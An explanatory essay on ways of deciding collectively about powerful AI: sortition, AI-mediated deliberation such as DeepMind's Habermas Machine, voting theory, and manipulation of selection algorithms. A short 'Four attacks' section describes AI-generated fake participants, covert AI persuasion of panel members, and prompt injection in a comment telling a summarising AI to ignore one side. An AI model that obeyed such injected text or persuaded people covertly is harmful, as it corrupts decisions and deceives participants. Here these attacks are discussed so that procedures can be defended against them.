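# Ways of deciding collectively about powerful AI: sortition, AI-mediated deliberation, quadratic voting, liquid democracy and futarchy

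## What has to be decided about powerful AI, and who decides now

Collective decision-making is the process by which a group arrives at one choice that counts as the group's own. Its members usually start with different wishes and different beliefs about what will happen, and some procedure has to turn these into a single result, a step called aggregation. An election aggregates by counting ballots, a jury by talking until its members agree, a stock market by letting people trade until a price settles. Five less familiar procedures, one of them as old as ancient Athens, are candidates for decisions about powerful AI:

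- sortition, which means choosing the decision-makers by lottery
- AI-mediated deliberation, a discussion in which an AI system summarises views, drafts shared statements or moderates
- quadratic voting, which records how strongly people care
- liquid democracy, in which people may pass their vote to somebody else
- futarchy, in which people vote on a measure of success and markets pick the policy they expect to raise it most

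The decisions concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Someone has to decide whether to train a new model and, once it exists, whether to release it and to whom. Someone also has to set the rules for what the model refuses to do and whose instructions it follows when two people want opposite things. Other decisions are how much risk is acceptable and who gets the benefits, which depends on prices, early access, taxes and share ownership.

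In practice these decisions are made together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described developers as choosing between two harms, since not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless". Whoever sets the date of a training run therefore also decides how much risk to accept and how long people wait for the benefits.

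### Who decides today

The executives of a handful of companies make most of these decisions. Dario Amodei, who wrote that essay, runs one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave two main reasons in the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and it wanted better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what people intend. No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News'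 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Anthropic chose the length of the delay, set the standard the model has to meet, and will judge whether the model meets it. The company would also judge for itself whether the condition for a larger promise has been met. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

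Anthropic let outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. ABC News reported their estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Karpf (2026) doubts that this kind of access has much effect. Amodei had compared it to banking supervision, but Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

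Competition also limits what any one company will choose. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of the whole field. Even though they work at these companies, they had to petition the US government to support an international effort to build such tools.

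The government's main step so far has not changed who decides. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day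 of accelerating ambition*.

In early December the companies agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" for a first compliance meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. If an auditor concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the accord would give no public body the power to block the release.

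Congress could change that. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to shift when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also complained that politics moves slowly, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Some companies and governments have consulted the public on AI, but generally without handing over any of the decisions listed above.

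### What the word "democratic" leaves open

This arrangement can reasonably be called undemocratic. A state or an organisation is more democratic, and less autocratic, when the people who live under its decisions can choose the decision-makers, criticise them and remove them. By that measure, a company whose leaders answer to a board and shareholders scores low with respect to everyone else its models affect.

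But suppose Congress took over release decisions tomorrow. It could give them to an agency head whom an elected president appoints and can dismiss. It could hold a referendum, or convene 150 residents chosen by lot, or let the public vote on a goal and leave the choice of means to a market. All of these could sit at the democratic end of the axis, and they could easily produce different decisions about the same model. They differ on four questions:

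1. Who takes part?
2. What do they submit: a preference, a forecast, a piece of text?
3. How does the procedure combine what they submit?
4. Does the result bind anyone?

Questions two and three correspond to the distinction Pournaras (2025) drew in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* between the ballot format and the method of counting. The method of counting can change the result even when every ballot stays the same. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents divide 50,000 Swiss francs among 33 proposed projects. Each of the 1,703 voters had ten points to spread over at least three projects. Under the usual method, the most popular projects win until the money runs out. Aarau instead used equal shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, so a popular but expensive project can lose to several cheaper ones that together satisfy more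 voters.

The five designs answer the four questions like this:

| Design | Who takes part | What they submit | How it becomes one result | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition | Residents drawn by lottery | Arguments, then votes on recommendations, after hearing evidence | Discussion, then a vote | Usually advisory |
| AI-mediated deliberation | Whoever the organiser invites | Written opinions and reactions to drafts | An AI system drafts statements; participants judge them | Usually advisory |
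| Quadratic voting | Everyone on the voter roll | Votes bought with credits; v votes on one issue cost v² credits | Adding up the votes | The organiser decides |
| Liquid democracy | Every member | A vote, or the name of a delegate | Delegates cast the votes they hold; then a count | The organiser decides |
| Futarchy | Voters and traders | Votes on a measure of success; trades that express forecasts | The option with the best predicted score wins | Yes in the full version; prices can also merely advise |

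One process can combine elements of several of these designs. Sortition mainly determines who takes part, so a panel chosen by lot could still vote with credits, as in quadratic voting.

### A release decision, and two kinds of disagreement

Suppose a national regulator has the legal power to decide on releases, and a developer brings it a new frontier model. The model is unusually good at proposing new medicines. It is also unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. The regulator can withhold the model, give access to vetted users such as hospitals and security firms, or allow general release.

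People will disagree about this partly over facts and partly over values. The factual questions include how likely it is that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital network within a year of general release, and how many useful drugs the vetted laboratories would find without everyone else's help. Nobody knows the answers yet, but at least some will become clear over time. The value questions include how large a chance of a hospital shutdown is worth accepting for medicines that arrive two years sooner, and whether it is fair for a vetted few to have a tool that others lack. As a rough test, two people differ about values if they would still disagree when both knew exactly what would follow from each option.

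The public argument over Anthropic's delay is largely factual. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks of AI can become "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants very small risk too. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reaching it would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown might be enough. How long it takes to learn to align a superintelligent system doesn't depend on either man's values. But when Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", he combines a forecast with what is at least partly a value judgement.

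The distinction matters because the designs suit different kinds of question. Quadratic voting measures how much people want something. If 60% of voters think the hospital attack is unlikely, that is evidence about the risk only to the extent that they know something about it. Market prices can summarise what traders expect to happen, but they can't determine what a society ought to want, so futarchy needs a separate vote on that. In practice, much of the trouble comes from phrases like "safe enough", which combine an estimate of the danger with a limit on how much danger is acceptable.

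### Why no voting rule is proof against manipulation

Say the regulator asks a panel of 100 people to rank the three options, and the rankings come out as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Withhold | Vetted access | General release |
| 33 | Vetted access | General release | Withhold |
| 32 | General release | Withhold | Vetted access |

The last group's reasoning is coherent because its members fear a powerful tool in the hands of a privileged few more than they fear having no tool at all. When the options are compared two at a time, withholding beats vetted access by 67 to 33, vetted access beats general release by 68 to 32, and general release beats withholding by 65 to 35. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member ranks the options consistently.

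In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and he set two modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should rank it higher. The group's order of any two options should also depend only on how people rank those two, so that opinions about a third option cannot reverse it. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, a rule under which one person's preferences always prevail, meets both conditions.

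Every acceptable rule therefore gives something up, often the independence from third options. On this panel, that would give a good deal of power to whoever writes the agenda. If they leave out general release, withholding wins. If they leave out withholding, vetted access wins, and if they leave out vetted access, general release wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a companion result in the 1970s. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options could win, then either one person dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. For example, if each panel member casts one vote, for their favourite option, withholding wins with 35 votes, which is the worst outcome for the 33 who favour vetted access. If four of those 33 vote for general release instead, it wins by 36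 to 35, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

Ballots that use points or credits are also open to strategic voting. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them because it covers only rankings, but Gibbard proved that under almost any procedure with three or more possible outcomes and no element of chance, somebody's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. Pournaras, who favours point-based ballots, accepts that they can be manipulated but argues that they encourage compromise and represent more people.

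There are narrow exceptions. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true with three options if everyone's views run along a line from cautious to permissive, so that nobody ranks the middle option last, and the rule picks the median voter's first choice. That exception doesn't apply here, because 32 members put vetted access last. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it leaves the decision to luck. For most real decisions, the useful questions about a rule are how much a manipulator would have to know and spend, and whether anyone would notice.

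### Four attacks

The four strategic voters were at least real people who were entitled to vote and acted for themselves. Capable AI systems, and the companies that own them, could manipulate a vote in ways that go well beyond what these voters did.

The simplest attack is for one person to pose as many participants, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If the regulator had recruited its panel through an open website, four invented members would have been enough to swing the vote to general release, and an AI system can give each of them a plausible history and a distinct way of writing. Every defence against this costs money, reduces privacy or makes taking part less convenient.

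Collusion occurs when real participants coordinate, openly or in secret, under a procedure that assumes they act independently. The developer might pay a few members for their votes, or two groups might trade support across several decisions.

Unacceptable persuasion is harder to define, because deliberation consists of people trying to change each other's minds. The worry is that one side could do this privately and at scale, for instance by using an AI system to talk to each panel member separately and say whatever is most likely to persuade that person, true or not.

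The last attack is tampering with an AI component of the procedure. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on using AI to find out what people prefer, to help them choose delegates and to design voting rules. Each use gives an attacker a new target. A participant might hide a command in a written comment, telling the system that summarises the discussion to ignore everyone who favours withholding, which security researchers call prompt injection. The summarising system might also be biased from the start if the regulator has rented it from the company whose model is under review.

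## Choosing participants by lot

The regulator in the example can make its panel much harder to pack by inviting people at random instead of letting them sign up on a website. Ancient Athens filled its council and most of its public offices by lottery, and many countries still choose jurors this way. The modern version is the citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. These assemblies have become fairly common. Organisers used Panelot, a free website that runs the final draw, to select 1,071 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to Flanigan and Volić (2026) in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*.

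### From the letter to the recommendations

If the regulator wants 40 members, it begins by writing to several thousand randomly chosen addresses. This is difficult in places like Germany, where each municipality keeps its own residents' contact details, so organisers can only write to people in a limited number of towns. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, presents ways to choose the towns that still give every resident the same chance of receiving a letter.

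Typically, 2 to 5% of the people invited agree to take part (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, 2021). These volunteers form the pool, and each gives their age, gender, education, region and sometimes their opinions on the topic. Older and more educated people usually volunteer more often, so the organisers set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

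A computer then draws a panel that meets all the quotas. Organisers can do the last step in public to show that the draw is honest. For an assembly in Michigan, software prepared 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits live. Every volunteer could check their chances of being chosen by looking up how many of the panels included them.

The members then spend from a weekend to most of a year on the subject. They read a briefing, question experts and talk in small groups, which the organisers mix by background and attitude. Finally they vote on recommendations. Organisers often pass on only those that more than 75% of members support, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). The government that commissioned the assembly usually decides what happens next.

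### Why quotas and equal chances conflict

Suppose 200 people volunteer for the regulator's panel, and only 40 of them have no degree. About half the population has no degree, so the regulator reserves half the seats for volunteers without one.

| Group | Volunteers | Seats | Chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Degree | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

A plain lottery would give all 200 volunteers the same 20% chance, but the panel would have only 8 members without a degree on average. The regulator can have both a representative panel and equal chances only if people with and without degrees volunteer at the same rate.

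With one set of quotas, the fairest draw simply gives everyone within a group the same chance of being chosen. Real panels have several sets, and each person counts towards all of them, so even working out whether a valid panel exists can be extremely hard for a computer. Older software therefore filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each person's chance of being chosen.

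LEXIMIN, an algorithm introduced by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, controls each person's chance of selection. It makes the smallest chance as large as the quotas allow, then the second smallest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest odds for drawing each one. It then adds another such panel that would make the odds fairer, recalculates, and repeats until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel from the list using those odds.

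They compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older algorithm from the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, on data from ten real panels. On one of them, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. On the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a worse chance under LEGACY than anybody had under LEXIMIN. These volunteers tended to have many characteristics that were common in the pool. To make up for their lower chances by volunteering more often, they would have to accept invitations about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible because the average acceptance rate is 2 to 5%.

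### What a liar gains

Organisers mostly have to trust what people write on the forms. In the example, a graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of 41 people competing for 20 seats, which raises their chance of selection from 12.5% to 49%. If selected, the graduate takes a seat meant for someone without a degree.

Now suppose an attacker gets 40 fake volunteers into the pool, all claiming to have no degree. Eighty people then compete for 20 seats, and the attacker can expect to win 10 of them, a quarter of the panel. If the fakes claimed to have degrees, they would win about 4. Ten seats are far short of a majority, but ten members voting together can block any recommendation that needs more than 75% support.

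Random invitations make this attack expensive. If the regulator sends 5,000 letters in a city with 500,000 addresses, an attacker would need to control about 4,000 addresses to receive 40 letters. Buying invitations from recipients would be cheaper, so the organiser also has to check that each person who turns up is the one it invited.

LEXIMIN can make lying much more profitable than in the simple example, as Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*. Their construction works like this. Suppose the regulator also reserves half the seats for people who are worried about AI and half for people who aren't, and the 200 volunteers are:

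- 140 worried graduates
- 30 unworried graduates
- 30 worried people without degrees

Nobody in the pool is both unworried and without a degree. The only way to meet the quotas is to take 20 people from each group of 30, which leaves the 140 worried graduates with no chance of selection. If one of them falsely claims to be unworried and to have no degree, a panel that includes this person has room for exactly one of the other 139. Those 139 have a chance only on such panels. Because LEXIMIN raises the smallest chances as far as it can, it puts the liar on every panel, raising that person's chance from zero to 100%.

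Flanigan, Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of simple lies, using data from eight real panels. Volunteers who claimed the most underrepresented answer to every question could gain a lot under LEXIMIN, even when the researchers made the pool several times larger.

Two newer methods hold down the gains. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed Goldilocks, which penalises very high chances as well as very low ones. If *max*, *min* and *avg* are the highest, lowest and average chance of selection, its standard version minimises

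*max*/*avg* + *avg*/*min*.

On seven of nine real panels, it came within 10% of the best possible result at both ends. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because on four of the nine panels the quotas guaranteed someone a seat under any method.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Its algorithm, MaxEntropy, does this by counting valid panels efficiently, because drawing 40 names over and over until a draw meets all the quotas would take far too long. MaxEntropy handled 78 of 86 real selection problems. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about the pool, no method reduces the possible gains from lying at a faster rate as the pool grows. However, volunteers' chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN.

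In the lopsided pool above, Goldilocks would also guarantee the liar a seat, and a draw with equal odds for every valid panel would seat the liar more than 99% of the time, because nearly all the valid panels include that person. The regulator would do better to act before the draw, either by dropping a quota that depends on an answer nobody can check or by recruiting more people. In the simple example, doubling the pool to 400 with the same mix cuts a liar's chance of a seat from 49% to 25%, and 40 fakes would win fewer than 7 seats instead of 10.

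How often people lie is unclear. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that those who do usually claim to belong to a marginalised group, lie about things that are hard to verify and act alone. None of those organisers was running a panel on whether a company could sell a product worth billions, where people might have more reason to lie.

### Arguments for and against lotteries

In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that voters can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, and on technical subjects voters mostly don't. Well-funded companies do know, and they can help or hurt a politician's next campaign. People chosen by lot don't have to campaign, so companies can't influence them this way. Guerrero would have laws made by legislatures that each cover a single subject, with about 300 members drawn by lot for three-year terms.

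The political scientist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that groups solve problems better when their members think differently, and that choosing members by lottery preserves the variety of the population. She draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. That assumption is reasonable when asking how criminals might misuse a model, but much less so when deciding how much misuse to accept in return for new medicines. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, that would write a bill of rights to guide AI development.

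A simpler argument for sortition is that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of power. Selection algorithms therefore matter politically, because a volunteer with a 0.03% chance of being selected has little share in that power.

The most common objection is that panel members aren't accountable to voters. If the panel votes for general release and a hospital network goes down, nobody can vote the members out. Defenders usually reply that assemblies only advise, so elected officials still decide and take the blame. In Ireland, the government and parliament commit in advance to responding to recommendations in detail, according to the Citizens' Assembly website. But limiting assemblies to advice sacrifices much of what Guerrero wanted, since the officials whom companies can influence keep the final say. He would answer the accountability objection by arguing that elections provide less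 accountability than people think. For a release decision, an advisory panel whose recommendations the regulator must accept or publicly rebut seems a sensible compromise.

Lack of expertise is a more serious problem for a panel on AI than for most assemblies. A panel of 40 may include no one who can interpret a test of a model's hacking ability. Juries face the same difficulty in fraud and medical trials, and they cope by listening to specialists who disagree. That works reasonably well when the remaining question is one of values, such as how large a risk is worth taking, but less well for estimating the risk itself. Panel members won't become good at forecasting cyberattacks in three weekends, so the panel should get that estimate from people with a track record in forecasting and spend its time deciding what to do about the risk.

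Another objection is that most people never agreed to let these 40 decide, and at least 95% of those invited usually decline. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the more a panel learns, the less it thinks like the public it was meant to mirror, so everyone else has to defer to conclusions they might not share. One reply is to put the panel's proposal to a referendum, as Ireland and British Columbia have done. That could work for standing rules about AI, but a decision about one model would probably be out of date before a vote could be held.

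### What governments did with the recommendations

The Canadian province of British Columbia ran one of the earliest large assemblies. In 2004 it chose 160 people by lot, mostly one man and one woman from each electoral district, and asked them whether to change the voting system. After most of a year they backed a proportional system by 146 votes to 7. The government held the referendum it had promised, but had set the threshold for passing at 60%. In 2005, 57.7% voted yes, so the voting system stayed the same. In a second vote in 2009, support fell to 39%.

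Ireland has the best-known successes. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 was made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Opinion was already shifting on both subjects, so it is hard to say how much difference the assemblies made.

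The rest of the Irish record is patchier. By January 2016 the government had accepted only seven of the convention's recommendations (17%), rejected another seven and deferred 41%, according to politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016). But formal responses can understate or overstate how much changes. The government never formally answered the convention's 12 proposals for reforming the lower house of parliament, yet the house adopted most of them in June 2016, according to politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a Citizens' Assembly* (2018). When the government responded to a later assembly on biodiversity, the Citizens' Assembly (2024) reported that only 10 of 159 recommendations were not going ahead, but 134 were "in progress" and just 15 were already being implemented.

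In France, 150 people worked for more than eight months on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. The CESE, a state advisory council, organised the convention, and the members gave the government 149 proposals. President Macron committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. Estimates of what followed differ:

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in modified form | Not adopted |
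|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| LSE | 20% | 51% | 29% |

*What went wrong with the French climate convention* counted the recommendations that appeared in the government's climate bill and in executive orders. LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* counted those the government had implemented, and found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation. By either count, far fewer than 146 of the 149 recommendations survived intact. A panel that recommends binding limits on AI companies should expect its recommendations to be weakened or dropped too, unless the law gives them some force.

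These percentages measure influence and are weak evidence of quality. A government can raise its adoption rate by asking only questions whose likely answers it already supports.

### Do members actually change their minds?

The best evidence comes from deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think given the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

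In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five major issues over a long weekend, while a control group answered the same surveys without attending. The participants' policy views became considerably less polarised than the control group's. The comparison shows that the event as a whole changed minds, but it can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the reading or of spending a weekend in a hotel with strangers.

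An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, got closer. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, while the other half did the reverse. A survey of everyone midway showed that discussion changed views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than views about the airport, which was already a familiar local dispute. The release of AI models may be shifting from a subject few people have thought about to a familiar dispute. People can change their minds without becoming better informed, so it matters who wrote the briefing.

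### How a small panel goes wrong

Some of the trouble is due to chance. If 60% of the public would favour vetted access after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 40 has about a 7% chance of producing a majority against it. With 150 members, the chance is about 0.5%.

A larger panel doesn't fix volunteer bias. People who accept the invitation probably differ from the rest in ways that no form records, such as how much they trust institutions or how interested they are in AI. Quotas also work one characteristic at a time. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, a panel can have the right number of women and of young people but still have too few young women. The regulator could add a quota for attitudes to AI, but people can lie about their attitudes. Members who drop out at the last minute can also upset the balance, so Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth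 (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton*, studied how to choose panels that stay representative when some members don't show up.

Whoever controls the briefing can steer the panel without contacting its members. *How Ireland Fell Out of Love with Citizens' Assemblies*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper University Express, argues that the Irish government controls what evidence assemblies see, and that their findings increasingly support what the government is already moving towards. The problem is worse with a frontier model, because the developer has probably run many of the important tests and employs many of the people who understand them. If the developer leaves one alarming result out of the briefing, 40 lay members are unlikely to notice.

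The regulator has some fairly good defences against this. It can require the developer to hand over all its test results and penalise it for holding any back. It can also have both the developer's critics and its supporters approve the briefing, and let members call their own witnesses. The French convention heard experts who disagreed with each other, which helps. But dozens of experts also helped the members draft the measures, and people who help draft a text have a lot of influence over it.

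Members can also be bribed or pressured. Before the draw, nobody knows whom to bribe, and de Azevedo and Gölz count the unpredictability of their method as an advantage for this reason. Afterwards, the 40 members can be identified, and a company with billions at stake needs to win over only 21 of them, or 10 if it just wants to block a recommendation. Keeping names private until the panel has voted makes members harder to find. A secret ballot prevents anyone who pays for a vote from checking whether they got it. A shorter assembly reduces the time available for pressure, but also gives members less time to learn.

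Finally, members will consult chatbots. An organiser can take away phones for an afternoon, but can't stop members at home from asking an AI system to explain a test report or how to vote on it. If the developer under review makes that system, the developer can influence members privately, without opposing experts hearing what is said. Even a neutral chatbot will make members' opinions less independent if they all consult it.

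A ban on members using AI assistants would be almost impossible to enforce. It is probably better to provide one assistant from a company with no stake in the decision, keep a record of its answers, and ask members to share whatever they learn elsewhere with the assembly, where the experts can challenge it. Organisers may well be using AI by then too, since McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies* lists eleven possible uses over the life of an assembly.

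## Using AI to find statements a group can accept

According to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), most citizens' assemblies have only 50 to 200 members, partly because they need trained facilitators. Somebody also has to turn days of talk into recommendations that members will vote for. In AI-mediated deliberation, a language model does some of this work. Its most ambitious task is to write a group statement, a text that as many members as possible can accept. If this worked well, the regulator could hear from 40,000 people instead of 40.

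The best-known system of this type is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system copies a technique of human mediators, who sometimes meet each side separately and then propose a deal. The participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question, as follows:

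1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get a few winning statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
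6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The language model uses the critiques to write new candidates, which go through the same simulated and real elections.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022. Tessler and colleagues trained the larger one on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the smaller one on the rankings that members of those groups gave.

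To see how the simulated election works, suppose five members of the regulator's panel have written their opinions, and the language model produces three candidates rather than 16:

- **A:** Withhold the model until hospitals have repaired the flaws it can find.
- **B:** Give vetted hospitals, laboratories and security firms access now, and decide about general release in six months.
- **C:** Release the model to everyone and watch for misuse.

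The second model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | B | A | C |
| Dev | C | B | A |
| Ella | C | B | A |

Counting only first choices would give A and C two votes each and put B last. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. B wins because three of the five people prefer it to A (Chloe, Dev and Ella) and three prefer it to C (Ana, Ben and Chloe).

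Ana might then object that six months is an arbitrary date, and Dev that small laboratories will never get through the vetting. A revised statement could allow general release once hospitals have fixed the flaws the model found in tests, and offer small laboratories a simpler route to access. Ana and Dev might both prefer that to B, although they started with opposing views.

Comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle, as it did for the regulator's panel of 100. With three options, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities. On that panel, the narrowest majority was 65 to 35 for general release over withholding, so withholding would win. For longer cycles, the method uses chains of victories that lead from one option to another, and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.

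A language model that writes 16 drafts will often write much the same thing several times. If only first choices counted, similar drafts would split their supporters' votes and could let a less popular one win. The Schulze method also avoids this problem, because copying a statement neither helps nor hurts it.

Members can still manipulate it, though. On the panel of 100, four of the 33 people who favour vetted access could again make general release win by ranking it first. That would cut the majority for vetted access over general release from 68 to 64, making it the narrowest of the three majorities. In the simulated election, the system infers the rankings from what people write, so a member can try to influence them by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold.

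### What the experiments found

In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part, most of them through a crowdsourcing website. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. However, the mediators were amateurs and couldn't revise their statements after hearing critiques, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced professional.

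A further 155 people who hadn't taken part rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or how well they included the minority.

Critiques seem to improve the statements. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. That might only have shown that people like whatever they have just worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the statements. Members ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

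The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five typically moves it by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

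Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups didn't become less divided. So the statements had an effect beyond showing people what others think. That effect may not depend on an AI writing the statement, because views converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won.

The treatment of minorities is harder to judge. The researchers used software to estimate how far each text leaned towards yes or no. On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Estimating how far a text leans also can't show whether it includes the minority's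 reasons, since a statement could lean towards Ana's side without mentioning hospitals.

Finally, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, and they met online for three one-hour sessions. Across the groups, views shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard from no experts, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe something false about a model's hacking ability, the statement may well repeat it.

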